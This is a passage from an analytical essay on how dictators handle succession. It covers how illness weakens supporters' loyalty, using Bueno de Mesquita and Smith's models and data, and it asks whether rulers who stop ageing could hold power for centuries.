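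*The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee, 2026) notes that North Korea's Kim Jong Il did not reveal even the name of his son and heir, Kim Jong Un, to the public until the year before he died. The son became a general in September 2010 and took over when his father died in December 2011. Waiting so long makes sense in Zhou's model, because a ruler close to death has least to fear from an heir. But it left Kim Jong Un, then in his late twenties, among officials who had served his father for decades. In December 2013 he had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, executed. In 2017 assassins killed his half-brother Kim Jong Nam in Malaysia, an attack the United States and South Korea blamed on his government. Power passed from father to son without a visible struggle, and the killing of relatives came afterwards, much as it had in the peaceful Ottoman accessions of 1574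 and 1595.

### When supporters accept a son

Sons have taken over in only a minority of modern dictatorships outside the monarchies. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee 2007) tested Tullock's argument on 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War who had held power for at least three years. It found 22 cases in which a son could plausibly have inherited.

He then asked which came first, the ruler or the party. In seven cases the ruler took power before the ruling party existed. Five of those rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases the party existed first, and only three sons took office. Which came first therefore correctly predicts 17 of the 22 outcomes.

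Brownlee argues that if a party has already chosen one ruler, the regime's leading members have a way to choose another, and several of them may hope to be picked. They have no tested way to agree if no party has ever done so, and the ruler's son is the one candidate everyone can identify. They may accept him because a struggle would be worse. Togo fits this pattern, since Eyadéma seized power in 1967, two years before he founded his party.

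Another possible explanation is that the ruler's supporters accept the son because they cannot safely refuse, since a ruler who creates his own party is probably stronger than one who rises through an existing party. The 22 cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Brownlee also left out Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu and Iraq under Saddam Hussein, where a son was the likely heir but the ruler fell for other reasons before the succession came up.

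The other relatives in his study behaved much as Kokkonen and Sundell's evidence about brothers would suggest. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic kept sending a brother abroad after the brother plotted against him. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea overthrew his uncle in 1979. His uncle was 18 years older, nearly the age gap between a father and a son, but Obiang had no assurance that he would inherit.

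Planning to hand power to a son can also bring a ruler down. Hosni Mubarak's apparent wish to pass the Egyptian presidency to his son Gamal angered part of the elite, and many observers count this among the causes of his fall in 2011. Good Authority reports a similar argument about Ali Abdullah Saleh in Yemen, whose attempt to install his son may have contributed to the country's civil war. Both rulers had other serious troubles, including mass protests, so it is hard to say how much their succession plans mattered. The cases do show a weakness in Tullock's advice, because naming even a patient son disappoints everyone else who hoped for the job.

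### Why most rulers name nobody

Konrad and Mui's *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* models an appointed prince who both threatens the king (the "elevated threat effect") and protects him against other challengers (the "barrier effect"). A single duke represents those challengers.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that without a prince the king has a 10% chance each year of losing his throne to the duke, and that appointing a prince reduces this to 4%. If the prince has a 3% chance each year of overthrowing the king, the total risk is about 7% and the king should appoint him. If the prince's chance is 8%, the total is about 12% and the king is safer with no heir.

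In the full model, the king also cares about how much of the wealth of government he can keep, since he has to share some of it. A ruler may therefore sensibly refuse to name a successor, even if his supporters would all be better off knowing who came next.

Lee, in an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, disputes the barrier effect. In Konrad and Mui's model the prince and the duke can never join forces, although real plots often depend on such alliances. In Lee's model they can, and the people the ruler has passed over matter more, because they know the successor will grow stronger and may attack before that happens. In the invented case, the garrison general might launch a coup on the day the ruler named the frontier general as successor. Lee finds that naming a successor makes the ruler safer only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly when the person chosen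 is already dangerous and the promise of the throne persuades him to wait.

Lee then considers why some rulers appoint people who later turn on them. Other plotters cannot tell whether a new heir is loyal. If they assume he is, they will not dare to approach him, and the heir may hold back because he expects no help. A ruler could then make himself safer by promoting a man he does not trust. The argument is ingenious, but it depends on the plotters misjudging a colleague they may have known for decades.

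Rulers' behaviour fits the view that heirs are usually a risk to them. Lee found that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023, and arrangements for hereditary succession about 3% of the time. If heirs made most rulers safer, more rulers would presumably have them. The figures are only indirect evidence, though, because they leave out informal heirs and rulers can misjudge what would protect them.

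According to Lee, Frantz and Stein reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that succession rules make coups harder to organise, because anyone who betrays a plot can hope to move up the line. An heir and his rivals also watch each other. Researchers may disagree partly because they treat very different heirs alike. A vice-president whom the ruler can dismiss at any time has good reason to seize power early, unlike a son whose future is secure under a long-established succession rule.

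The study of 79 deaths suggests another reason why rulers can leave the succession open. If supporters usually agree on a successor after a ruler dies, they lose less by serving a ruler who has named no heir, so they have less reason to force him to choose one.

### Handing over while alive

A ruler could avoid dying without an heir by retiring first and supervising his successor. In March 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan resigned after 29 years in power. His chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, became president, while Nazarbayev kept control behind the scenes as chairman of the security council. Many people thought Vladimir Putin saw this as a possible model for Russia.

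The arrangement lasted less than three years. In January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off large protests, and Tokayev used them to force Nazarbayev off the security council and to arrest the head of intelligence, a Nazarbayev ally. The rest of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev. The handover had not solved the crown-prince problem, because Nazarbayev still held power that his successor wanted but had given up the presidency, which would have made that power easiest to defend.

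Putin's earlier handover went better for him. Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency from 2008 to 2012 while Putin remained more powerful, and Medvedev then gave the office back. Nyerere managed to retire in Tanzania, where a strong party supported both him and his successor.

Berdimuhamedow passed the presidency of Turkmenistan to his son Serdar in 2022, and Hun Sen of Cambodia made his son Hun Manet prime minister in 2023. Both fathers kept powerful positions. A son has less reason than Tokayev had to turn on his patron, but it is too early to tell whether either arrangement will last until the father dies.

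Most strongmen have good reason to avoid retirement. Geddes and colleagues found that, among dictators who lost office when their regimes fell, leaders of party dictatorships escaped exile, prison and death 36% of the time if another dictatorship followed and 80% of the time if a democracy did. For personalist dictators, the figures were 16% and 36%. A party leader can hope to negotiate a safe exit, and his party may still exist afterwards to hold the new government to its word. A personalist dictator usually has no such organisation to protect him, so he has more reason to stay until he dies. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's later study, half of the personalist rulers who had passed 65 and governed for at least 20 years died in office.

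Putin had the constitution changed in 2020 so that he can stay in office until 2036, when he will be 83. Prospect argues that neither he nor Xi Jinping of China could guarantee an orderly succession even by naming a successor, because each dominates his country's politics so completely. Judging by earlier deaths in office, both regimes would probably outlast their leaders, and Xi's is more likely to because he leads an established party. But an established party does not guarantee an orderly succession. Malenkov and Beria belonged to one, and both lost the power they gained when Stalin died.

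## Why a ruler's failing health loosens supporters' loyalty

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 87% of regimes whose dictator died in office were intact a year later. But a dictator whose supporters know he is dying may lose power before he dies. He can no longer promise them much, so they may look for another patron. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Succession* (2017) added this danger to the theory of winning coalitions. Herz described supporters who feared a fight over who would rule next, but in this model supporters' loyalty weakens even if they expect an orderly handover, because the next ruler will want people of his own.

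### What loyalty is worth

A rival can offer a ruler's supporters everything in the treasury, but he cannot credibly promise to keep those supporters once he is in power. An established ruler has already replaced the people he did not trust, so the supporters who remain can expect to stay.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, explain how illness changes this. Let c be the chance that a new ruler keeps a given supporter. They set it equal to the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, so c is 0.1 for a ruler who needs 100 people out of a possible 1,000. Let h be the chance that the present ruler lives to the next period. A loyal supporter keeps his place if the ruler lives. If the ruler dies, he still has a chance c of keeping it under the next one. Altogether, his chance is

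h + (1 − h) × c

A supporter who defects to a rival has only the chance c. The difference between the two is the ruler's advantage over the rival:

h × (1 − c)

With c at 0.1, the advantage shrinks quickly as the ruler's health fails.

| Chance that the ruler lives to the next period (h) | Loyal supporter's chance of keeping his place | Ruler's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
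| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

A ruler who stayed healthy indefinitely would keep nearly all of his advantage over a rival. A dying ruler has almost none, so his supporters compare what he and the rival offer them today, and he has to pay them more than when he was healthy. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that rulers spend less on keeping supporters loyal the longer they have been in power, so an illness late in a long reign could be especially expensive.

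The loss matters most when the coalition is small, because a place in it is worth more. Suppose a place in a narrow regime's coalition is worth 100 more than life outside it. As h falls from 0.98 to 0.1, the value of staying loyal falls from about 88 to 9. In a democracy where the government needs half the voters, c is 0.5, and a place might be worth only 5 more than life outside, since most of what the government provides goes to everyone. The same fall in h lowers the value of loyalty there from about 2.5 to 0.25.

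### Deserting a dying man

Supporters may risk a coup against a dying ruler because they may have no say in who comes next if they wait for his death. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, write that some supporters "try to make their own luck" by influencing the succession. Others can desert the ruler at less risk by doing nothing when a crowd tries to overthrow him.

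A Hoover Institution essay gives several examples. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines lost his supporters as his lupus progressed, and fell in 1986. Rebels swept across Zaire in 1997 once it was clear that Mobutu Sese Seko was gravely ill. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, by contrast, showed no sign of illness and kept many of his well-paid supporters to the end. Only NATO air strikes stopped them from crushing the revolt of 2011.

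The essay also includes the Shah of Iran, who hid his cancer by smuggling in French doctors and visiting clinics under false names. He is a weaker example because he hid it well. Even the American government learned of it only months after he fled in January 1979, so it is hard to see how the news could have caused most of his soldiers to desert him. All these rulers also had other serious troubles, and cases picked to illustrate an argument cannot show how often illness decides whether supporters stay loyal.

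The 2017 model also implies that when a ruler becomes more likely to lose power in one way, he becomes more likely to lose it in others. If soldiers doubt that the ruler will live to reward them, they are less willing to shoot protesters. More people then dare to protest, which gives the ruler's inner circle a reason to remove him before protesters overthrow them all.

### Secrecy and heirs

The simplest defence is to hide the illness, because supporters who still believe h is high have no reason to leave. The leaders of Ethiopia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau and Malawi all died in office in 2012 after seeking treatment abroad and keeping their condition secret. Going abroad reduced the risk that doctors at home would talk. But secrecy can backfire, as it did when Shah Jahan's illness kept him out of sight and his sons heard false reports that he was dead.

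A ruler who cannot hide his illness can try to improve what his supporters expect after his death. If he names an heir who would keep a given supporter with probability k, that supporter's chance of keeping his place by staying loyal is h + (1 − h) × k. If k is 0.6, a ruler whose h has fallen to 0.1 has an advantage of 0.54 over a rival, compared with 0.09 if he has named nobody. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, family heirs helped keep supporters loyal to ailing rulers in North Korea, Syria and Cuba.

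This calculation leaves out the crown-prince problem. That problem eases as the ruler nears death, so he may get most of the benefit of naming an heir, at the lowest risk, by choosing one late.

An heir whom the supporters distrust weakens their loyalty further. If k is zero, the dying ruler's advantage disappears. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite while the economy collapsed because he went on paying them, but he lost it once his health was failing and his wife seemed likely to succeed him.

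### Working backwards from obituaries

To test the model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith needed to know which leaders had been seriously ill in office. Since leaders hide this, they worked backwards from obituaries, coding the causes of death of 1,048 leaders who had died within ten years of leaving office. In 446 cases the cause was a chronic illness, such as cancer, which people close to the leader would probably have noticed. In 122 it was an acute illness, such as an infection, which those people could hardly have foreseen. Many obituaries gave only "heart attack" or "natural causes", which made the deaths hard to classify.

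The main analysis covers 1,473 leaders of democracies and autocracies, 1,220 of whom lost office through domestic politics. It follows leaders who died in office until their deaths, which it does not count as removals. In the year a leader died of a chronic illness, his hazard of removal was nearly four times that of a healthy leader, and for other natural deaths it was about 2.5 times that of a healthy leader. Ten extra years of age raised the hazard by only about 20%.

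The effect is smaller when death is further away. The study scored closeness to death as 1 in the year of death, one half the year before, one third the year before that, and so on for five years. On this scale, a leader one year from death by chronic illness had about 1.9 times the usual hazard, and a leader two years away had about 1.5 times. Both figures depend on the scale because the study did not estimate each year separately.

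Even a fourfold increase in the risk of losing power leaves most dying rulers in office. If a healthy ruler has a 5% chance of losing power in a given year, one in his last year of life has about an 18% chance.

In an appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their main result with a broader definition of ill health, a different measure of democracy and another statistical method. The hazard near death from illness stayed between three and four times the normal level. It was still about 2.8 times the normal level when they used data from 1960 to 2001 and left out leaders in their last permitted term.

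The evidence that supporters were reacting to visible illness is weaker. If they were, chronic illness should be clearly more dangerous than unexpected illness. The estimates differ in the expected direction, but they are too imprecise to rule out chance. Some of the "other" deaths may also have been from chronic illnesses that the coders could not identify.

### Coups and the size of the coalition

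Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a leader who would die of a chronic illness the following year had about a 70% higher hazard of losing office by regular means, and a similar increase for coups and revolts. The analysis counts retirements as removals, so some of the increase in regular removals may come from sick leaders who chose to step down. Coups and revolts are a better guide to whether supporters desert a ruler, but they accounted for only 186 removals, and the estimate for them fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If illness had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about 9% of the time.

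The true effect on coups could be larger. Leaders often die during or soon after a coup, and the study counts those who were killed as healthy because nobody knows when they would have died naturally. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith excluded leaders who had outlived normal life expectancy, the result became highly significant.

They also conclude that illness is especially dangerous in small-coalition systems, but their figures do not establish this. When a ruler was near death from chronic illness, the estimated hazard was about four times the normal level in the smallest coalitions and a little over three times in the largest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in their 2022 study, which used a new measure of coalition size, serious illness raised the yearly chance of a coup attempt most in countries with middle-sized coalitions, by about six percentage points. The estimate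 for the smallest coalitions was negative, though imprecise.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that coups are hard to predict because rulers who expect them act to prevent them. A ruler who sees a plot coming will purge the plotters, and one who expects a popular uprising may give more people a say in politics to prevent it. A frightened ruler in a very narrow regime may also find it easier to purge in time. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both a coup and the absence of one can count as evidence for it.

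### Whether sick rulers fall because they govern badly

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when a country's leader was dying of a chronic illness, growth was about two percentage points higher in the year of death than it would otherwise have been. Other natural deaths made no clear difference. The two researchers argue that sick rulers spend more to keep their supporters and also loosen political control, both of which help the economy. The finding is evidence against another explanation, that sick rulers fall because they can no longer do the job, since the economy should then suffer in their last years.

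The argument about spending follows from the model. The argument about political control is more doubtful, since the Hoover Institution's essay for general readers on the same theory reports finding no ruler who used his approaching death to leave a democracy behind.

The higher growth may also be the reason some sick leaders were still in office, since leaders are less likely to lose power when the economy is growing. The test is evidence against the idea that illness ruins a leader's economic policy, but it cannot show that a sick leader can still notice a conspiracy.

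### What obituaries cannot show

The study codes illness after the fact, so it treats supporters as if they had known the true state of the leader's health at the time. But a cancer that eventually killed a leader may have been undetected when he lost power, and a false rumour of illness could have brought down a leader who went on to live for decades.

Losing power may also shorten a leader's life, since a deposed ruler can end up in prison or exile without his palace doctors. If he dies two years later, the study counts him as having been close to death when he fell, even if the fall helped to kill him. This would exaggerate how much illness threatens a ruler's hold on power. Counting murdered leaders as healthy would have the opposite effect, and these data can't show which error is larger.

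### Why deaths in office still look calm

The health study tracks whether rulers keep their jobs while they are alive, whereas the count of dictators' deaths tracks whether the regime survives after a ruler dies in office. Supporters who want to keep their privileges may desert a dying ruler and then agree on a successor after his death.

In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 and in declining health, and predicted that their regimes would probably survive their deaths. Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, lost power the following year and died less than two years later. Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, had been seriously ill since a stroke in 2013. The army forced him out in 2019 after weeks of mass protests, and he died in 2021. Insiders kept control in both countries, as the two researchers would have expected, but a count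 of rulers who died in office would leave out both men.

Counting only deaths in office leaves out rulers who lose power while ill, so it can overstate how often regimes survive a ruler's final illness. Suppose 100 dictators fall gravely ill. Thirty lose power before they die, and half of their regimes fall with them. The other 70 die in office, and 90% of their regimes survive. The deaths in office alone give a survival rate of 90%, but the rate for all 100 regimes is 78%.

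Rulers who stay in power until death have often removed their most dangerous rivals long before. Personalist rulers who have not yet done so can fall to coups early on, according to an interview published by Meduza (2023). Some rulers manage to hide their illness, and others name a successor their supporters can accept. Hugo Chávez could not hide his cancer, but in December 2012 he publicly named Nicolás Maduro as his chosen successor. He died in office three months later, and Maduro took over.

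## Would rulers who do not age end the problem of succession?

Marcos and Mobutu lost their supporters' loyalty once they were visibly dying. A ruler who did not age would escape this danger, and he could put off naming an heir for centuries. He could still lose power to a coup, a revolt or his own colleagues, as most rulers do today. The effect of longer lives therefore depends on how many rulers stay in power long enough for old age to matter.

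### Caplan, de Grey and the immortal tyrant

Caplan feared technology that solves succession partly because totalitarian regimes had become much milder under new leaders. In an Econlib preview of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. He asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or had merely been unlucky, and answered that "succession is the key to longevity". Life extension is the simplest technology of the kind he feared, since a regime can postpone succession for as long as its leader stays alive.

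The Communist Party governed the Soviet Union for 38 years after Stalin's death, and China's Communist Party has stayed in power since Mao's, but both parties treated people differently once these rulers were gone. If Stalin had not aged, the Soviet Union might have lasted about as long as it did, but with much more killing. Estimates of how many years a ruler would gain by not aging do not account for this harm.

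Aubrey de Grey, a scientist who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, is not worried about immortal tyrants. According to The New Atlantis, he argues that people could still assassinate them and that the spread of democracy will prevent tyranny. He adds that one lasting tyrant may be better than a succession of increasingly bad ones, and that he would have preferred Lenin to stay in power rather than be succeeded by Stalin.

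Charlie Rubin, who answered him in The New Atlantis, thinks assassination would become rarer, because a tyrant with endless life to lose would guard himself more carefully and an assassin would also have more to lose. This seems right about outsiders, but guards give less protection against a ruler's relatives, ministers and officers, who have killed far more rulers than rebellious peasants have.

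Rubin replies that democracy only narrowly defeated tyranny in the twentieth century, so nobody can count on the trend toward democracy continuing. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article from supporters of life extension, relies on that trend, as de Grey does. But even if the trend continues, it will reduce the number of dictatorships without necessarily shortening the ones that remain.

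De Grey's preference for Lenin depends on which tyrant is in power when ageing stops. The successor to a relatively mild dictator is quite likely to be harsher, while the successor to an exceptionally cruel one is likely to be milder, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Rubin also expects centuries of absolute power to make a tyrant's character worse.

Diana Schaub, a political scientist, raised the same fear in a debate with de Grey and others, collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. She asked whether a lifespan of 1,000 years would mean 1,000 years of someone like Stalin. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, replied that it would be better to prevent tyrants from emerging than to insist that everybody die before 100. That is a reasonable case for developing the medicine, but it does not address how long a tyrant who emerged anyway would last.

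### Sandberg's four years

Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at the University of Oxford, tried to calculate how much longer the most authoritarian leaders would rule if they did not age. He used a database of political leaders and a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises or lowers a ruler's risk of losing power. In his model, these leaders ruled for an average of 12 years or more with ageing, and four years longer without it. A reader quoted an interview with him about this under *Against immortality?* (Cotton-Barratt 2022), an essay about what ending ageing might do to society.

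Sandberg explained that few dictators die at home in bed. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk drops as he gets rid of his competitors, stays fairly low, and then slowly rises, partly because he is ageing. Most dictators are removed by the powerful people around them, who may get tired of waiting their turn.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the essay, found these figures only somewhat reassuring because he cares less about the average dictator than about the few who might rule for a very long time. If 2% of dictators could work out how to hold a country for more than 1,000 years, he argued, the existing data would probably not show it. A commenter on *Forever Leaders* similarly said that democratic leaders and dictators differ more in how widely their time in power varies than in its average length. Another pointed out that monarchies survived for generations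 even though their kings died. Justice Howard, who had started the discussion, replied that a ruler's death keeps change possible, though it does not guarantee liberty.

Cotton-Barratt suspects that if people had stopped ageing centuries ago, some dictator would have conquered the world and kept it. He would gladly lengthen lives by 10% or 50%, but would hesitate to make them 100 times longer until society had matured enough to cope. Matt Brooks replied that life extension would also preserve brilliant people who could work together against dictators. He argued that these people would become more numerous over time, because dictators lead dangerous lives and would die off faster. Cotton-Barratt answered that a dictator would attack the people who threatened him most, and gave China's Cultural Revolution as a possible example.

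Brooks also objected to waiting. He wrote that if a 200-year delay reduced the risk of a permanent tyranny only from 0.4% to 0.39%, billions of people would die for very little benefit. He made up both numbers, and his conclusion depends on them. Another commenter expected life extension to arrive in small steps, giving society time to notice the effects and adjust. A gradual arrival would help less if a dictator got the treatment long before his subjects did.

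In September 2025, Reuters reported that an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing had picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing how long people might live. Putin's interpreter said repeated organ transplants could make people younger, perhaps even immortal, and Xi mentioned predictions that people might live to 150 this century. Transplants alone would not be enough, because the brain would still age.

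### How rulers leave office

Data from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's study of leaders' health support Sandberg's claim that few dictators die of old age in office. The study sorted leaders into five groups by the size of the winning coalition, and the table below shows three of those groups. The columns add up to less than 100% because some leaders fit none of the four categories.

| How the leader left | Smallest coalitions | Second-smallest | Largest |
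|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by regular means | 24% | 57% | 95% |
| Irregular removal, such as a coup or revolt | 46% | 26% | 1% |
| Death in office | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Removal by a foreign power | 8% | 4% | 0% |

In the narrowest regimes, about 40 of 310 leaders died in office, and some of those deaths had little to do with old age. Irregular removal was more than three times as common as death in office.

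Age also makes irregular removal more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated that an extra ten years of age raises the hazard by about 60%, which compounds to a fourfold increase over 30 years. If the cause is physical decline, a ruler who stayed at a biological age of 50 would avoid the whole increase, and subtracting only the deaths in office would understate his gain. If older leaders fall more often because they have made more enemies, medicine would help less. Sandberg's estimate should include both deaths and removals, since he looked at how age changes the chance of losing power by any route.

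The averages also include many rulers who ruled too briefly for ageing to affect them. Half the leaders with the smallest coalitions were gone within about two and a half years. Old age matters much more among rulers who last. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that half of the personalist rulers who had passed 65 and governed for at least 20 years died in office. Cotton-Barratt is worried about these rulers.

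### How long an unageing ruler would last

Suppose a ruler takes power at 50 and, if he ages, has to stop at 80. Suppose also that his hazard of removal, h, is the same every year. The chance that he is still in power after t years without ageing is

(1 − h)^t

and he rules for 1/h years on average.

| Yearly hazard of removal | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
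|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 26 years | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

If rulers have a 5% chance each year of losing power for reasons other than ageing, ending ageing adds about four years to the average rule, which happens to match Sandberg's figure. About four in five rulers gain nothing because they have already lost power by the age of 80, while the rest gain an average of 20 years each. A 72-year-old ruler who faced the same yearly risk and could live to 150 would have about a 2% chance of still being in office at 150.

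Life extension lengthens a ruler's time in power most if he was already secure. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, old age is almost the only thing that ends his rule, and removing it raises his average time in power from 30 years to 1,000. Accidents alone would impose a similar limit. A commenter on *Against immortality?* calculated that people who kept the death rate of Americans aged 15 to 34, about 0.1% a year, would live a median of roughly 700 years. The last row of the table therefore describes a ruler whom nobody overthrows.

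No known group of rulers has been that safe. European kings under primogeniture came closest, with a roughly 0.7% chance of being deposed each year. If they had stopped ageing and that chance had stayed the same, about half would have lasted a century and about one in 1,100 would have lasted a millennium. But Tullock argued that they were safe because their sons could wait for them to die, which would no longer be true if kings did not age.

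### If the risk falls with time in power

The hazard may not be constant, as assumed, because rulers who survive their first years seem to become safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used a Weibull model, in which the hazard after t years is proportional to t^(p − 1), so it stays constant if p is 1 and falls over time if p is below 1. They estimated p at about 0.5 for leaders with the smallest coalitions, which makes the hazard after 25 years about a fifth of the hazard after one year.

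This makes very long reigns much more likely. Suppose half of a group of unageing rulers lose power within 13.5 years, as they would at a constant risk of 5% a year. If their risk falls in this way, about 15% last a century, compared with 0.6% at the constant risk, and about one in 400 lasts 1,000 years. The result depends heavily on the early years. If half the rulers lose power within 2.4 years, as leaders with the smallest coalitions did, only about 1% last a century, even with a falling risk.

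The estimate of 0.5 also combines different kinds of removal. In the smallest coalitions, regular removal became much less likely over time, but the hazard of coups and revolts stayed roughly constant. Dividing the 46% of leaders who fell to coups or revolts by their average time in office, 5.2 years, gives a hazard of about 9% a year. At that rate, only about one ruler in 12,000 would last a century, even if nothing else could remove him.

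Even where the hazard falls, individual rulers may not be getting safer. Imagine 1,000 unageing rulers, of whom 980 are weak and face a constant hazard of 5% a year, and 20 are strong and face a constant hazard of 0.1%. Their average hazard starts at 4.9%. A century later, about six weak rulers and 18 strong ones are still in power, and the average hazard is 1.3%. It has fallen because most of the weak rulers have lost power, although no ruler's own hazard has changed.

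A typical dictator can expect to become secure just by living longer if the fall in the data comes from purging rivals and choosing loyal supporters, but not if it comes from this kind of sorting. Both probably happen, and they are hard to tell apart using records of how long rulers lasted.

The same example shows why Cotton-Barratt distrusts the data. After 30 years, about as long as ageing allows, 230 of the 1,000 rulers would still be in power. If all 1,000 had faced a hazard of 5%, the number would be 215. In a sample of 310 leaders, the size of the group with the smallest coalitions, the difference would be about five people, which could easily be due to chance. Yet with ageing removed, seven of the 20 strong rulers would still be in power after 1,000 years. The records cannot rule out a few such rulers, though they do not show that any exist.

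### What an heir would do

So far the hazard has been a fixed number, but it depends on other people's decisions, which longer lives could change. The heir's decision is the easiest to work out. In the invented case, the ruler is 60, his son is 25, and both can expect to die at 75. The son will reign for 35 years if he waits, or 50 if he successfully seizes power today, so he should rebel only if his chance of success is above 35/50, or 70%.

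Now suppose the ruler stops ageing and does not share the treatment. If his chance of dying in an accident is 0.1% a year, there is only about a 5% chance that he will die during the son's remaining 50 years. A son who waits will reign for little more than a year on average, so he should rebel if his chance of success is above about 2.5%.

If neither of them ages and each has the same 0.1% chance a year of a fatal accident, the son is as likely to outlive his father as to die before him. Waiting is then worth half as much as a successful coup, so the threshold rises to 50%. But the first death will take 500 years on average, and an heir who cares more about the near future than the distant one will not put much value on a throne that far away. The last column of the table shows the thresholds for an heir who discounts the future by 2% a year.

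| Who ages | Threshold if all years count equally | Threshold with 2% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% | 59% |
| Only the heir | 2.5% | 2% |
| Neither | 50% | 5% |

These thresholds assume that the heir's title is secure. Suppose instead that he has a 1% chance each year of losing it, because his father dismisses him or a general takes the throne. The patient heir's threshold then falls from 70% to 60% if both men age. If neither ages, it falls from 50% to 8%, because he has to keep the title for much longer. Judging by the crown princes dismissed in China, 1% is probably not too high.

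The calculation also leaves out what the heir would lose if he failed. If failure means death, and a year as a prince is worth half as much as a year as ruler, every threshold moves halfway to 100%. The patient heir then needs an 85% chance of success if both men age, 51% if only he does, and 75% if neither does. An unageing prince is still more willing to rebel than he would be if his father were going to die, though having centuries of comfortable life to lose could make him very cautious.

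An unageing ruler would therefore be wise to give his heir the treatment too, because the most dangerous heir is one who grows old while his father does not. The ruler could also name no heir, or keep his heirs weak, as Aurangzeb did while his sons grew old waiting, but a weak successor might be unable to hold the state together. In Zhou's model, a ruler who does not age never reaches the safe last phase, when he is close to death, and stays in the dangerous middle phase, when he and a strong heir each fear that the other will move first.

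### What supporters would gain and lose

An end to ageing would clearly benefit the ruler's other supporters in one way. In the example used to illustrate Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of loyalty, a healthy ruler of 50 had an advantage of 0.88 over a rival, while a dying ruler had only 0.09. An unageing ruler with a 99.9% chance of living to the next period would have an advantage of 0.90. This is only slightly more than the healthy ruler's, but it would never fall to the dying ruler's level.

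The garrison general in the invented case is 55 and expects to live to 75. If the ruler dies in 15 years, the general could lose his privileges for his last five years. Under a ruler who does not age, he could hope to keep them for all 20.

A ruler might also hand out the treatment as a reward. Schaub suggested in Cato Unbound that a future Stalin might use agelessness as a tool of control. If the treatment had to be repeated, a supporter who defected would lose his remaining centuries of life along with his income. This could make the members of a small coalition extremely loyal. But it would also give rivals a reason to fight for the supply, and a rival who captured it could make the supporters the same offer.

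Longer lives would be worse for anyone hoping for promotion. Daniel Callahan, another contributor to the Cato Unbound debate, quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding, "When death is postponed, so is promotion." A colonel of 35 can put up with an old commander who will be gone in ten years. If the ruler and his generals never age, the colonel may never rise unless one of them dies or falls from power. The ruler could create new posts or dismiss some of his generals to make room. Dismissals would please the colonels, but the remaining generals would see that their own places were unsafe, which is what weakens loyalty in the model.

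### Whether long lives encourage cooperation

A ruler who expected to govern for centuries might treat people better. Heye Groß, another of Cotton-Barratt's critics, argued that people with no fixed limit on their lives would be playing the prisoner's dilemma endlessly. In this game, each player gains by cheating once, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Groß wrote that cooperation is the best policy when the game has no end.

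Longer lives encourage cooperation mainly among rulers who are already secure. Suppose a ruler gains G by breaking a promise to his supporters, but loses L in every later year because they no longer trust him. He does better to keep the promise if L multiplied by his expected years in power is greater than G. If his annual risk of removal is 5%, the end of ageing raises those expected years from 16 to 20, which changes his decision only when G is between 16 and 20 times L. If the risk is 0.1%, they rise from 30 to 1,000, and he should keep nearly every promise. Even then, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because players in an endless game can also go on punishing each other.

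This reasoning does not fit coups well, because it relies on the threat that the injured party will retaliate later, and a dead ruler cannot retaliate. A longer future also increases what a general could gain from a coup, as well as what the general could lose. A general who is confident of winning may rule for centuries afterward.

In the comments at The New Atlantis, a reader named Simon Dufour suggested that immortal people would pursue their goals slowly and avoid big risks. Rubin agreed that an immortal tyrant might be more patient, but thought this could make him more insidious. Conspirators might likewise be more patient, attempting fewer coups but waiting for a better chance of success. Nobody has data on people with such long futures, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

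### A death without warning

If an unageing ruler has a 0.1% risk of a fatal accident each year, he has about a 10% chance of dying within a century and a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 years, even if nobody overthrows him. Hugo Chávez and Kim Jong Il could wait until near the end of their lives to present an heir to the public, but a ruler who does not age would have no years of decline in which to prepare, because he would not know when he was close to death.

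A ruler's sudden death need not lead to a fight over succession. When President Samora Machel of Mozambique died in a plane crash in October 1986, the ruling party installed Joaquim Chissano within three weeks. But Machel had governed for only 11 years, and the party had chosen a leader before, which, if Brownlee is right, made it easier to choose another. If a ruler died after more than 200 years in power, his regime might have no experience of choosing a leader, and several people around him might have spent two centuries preparing to replace him.

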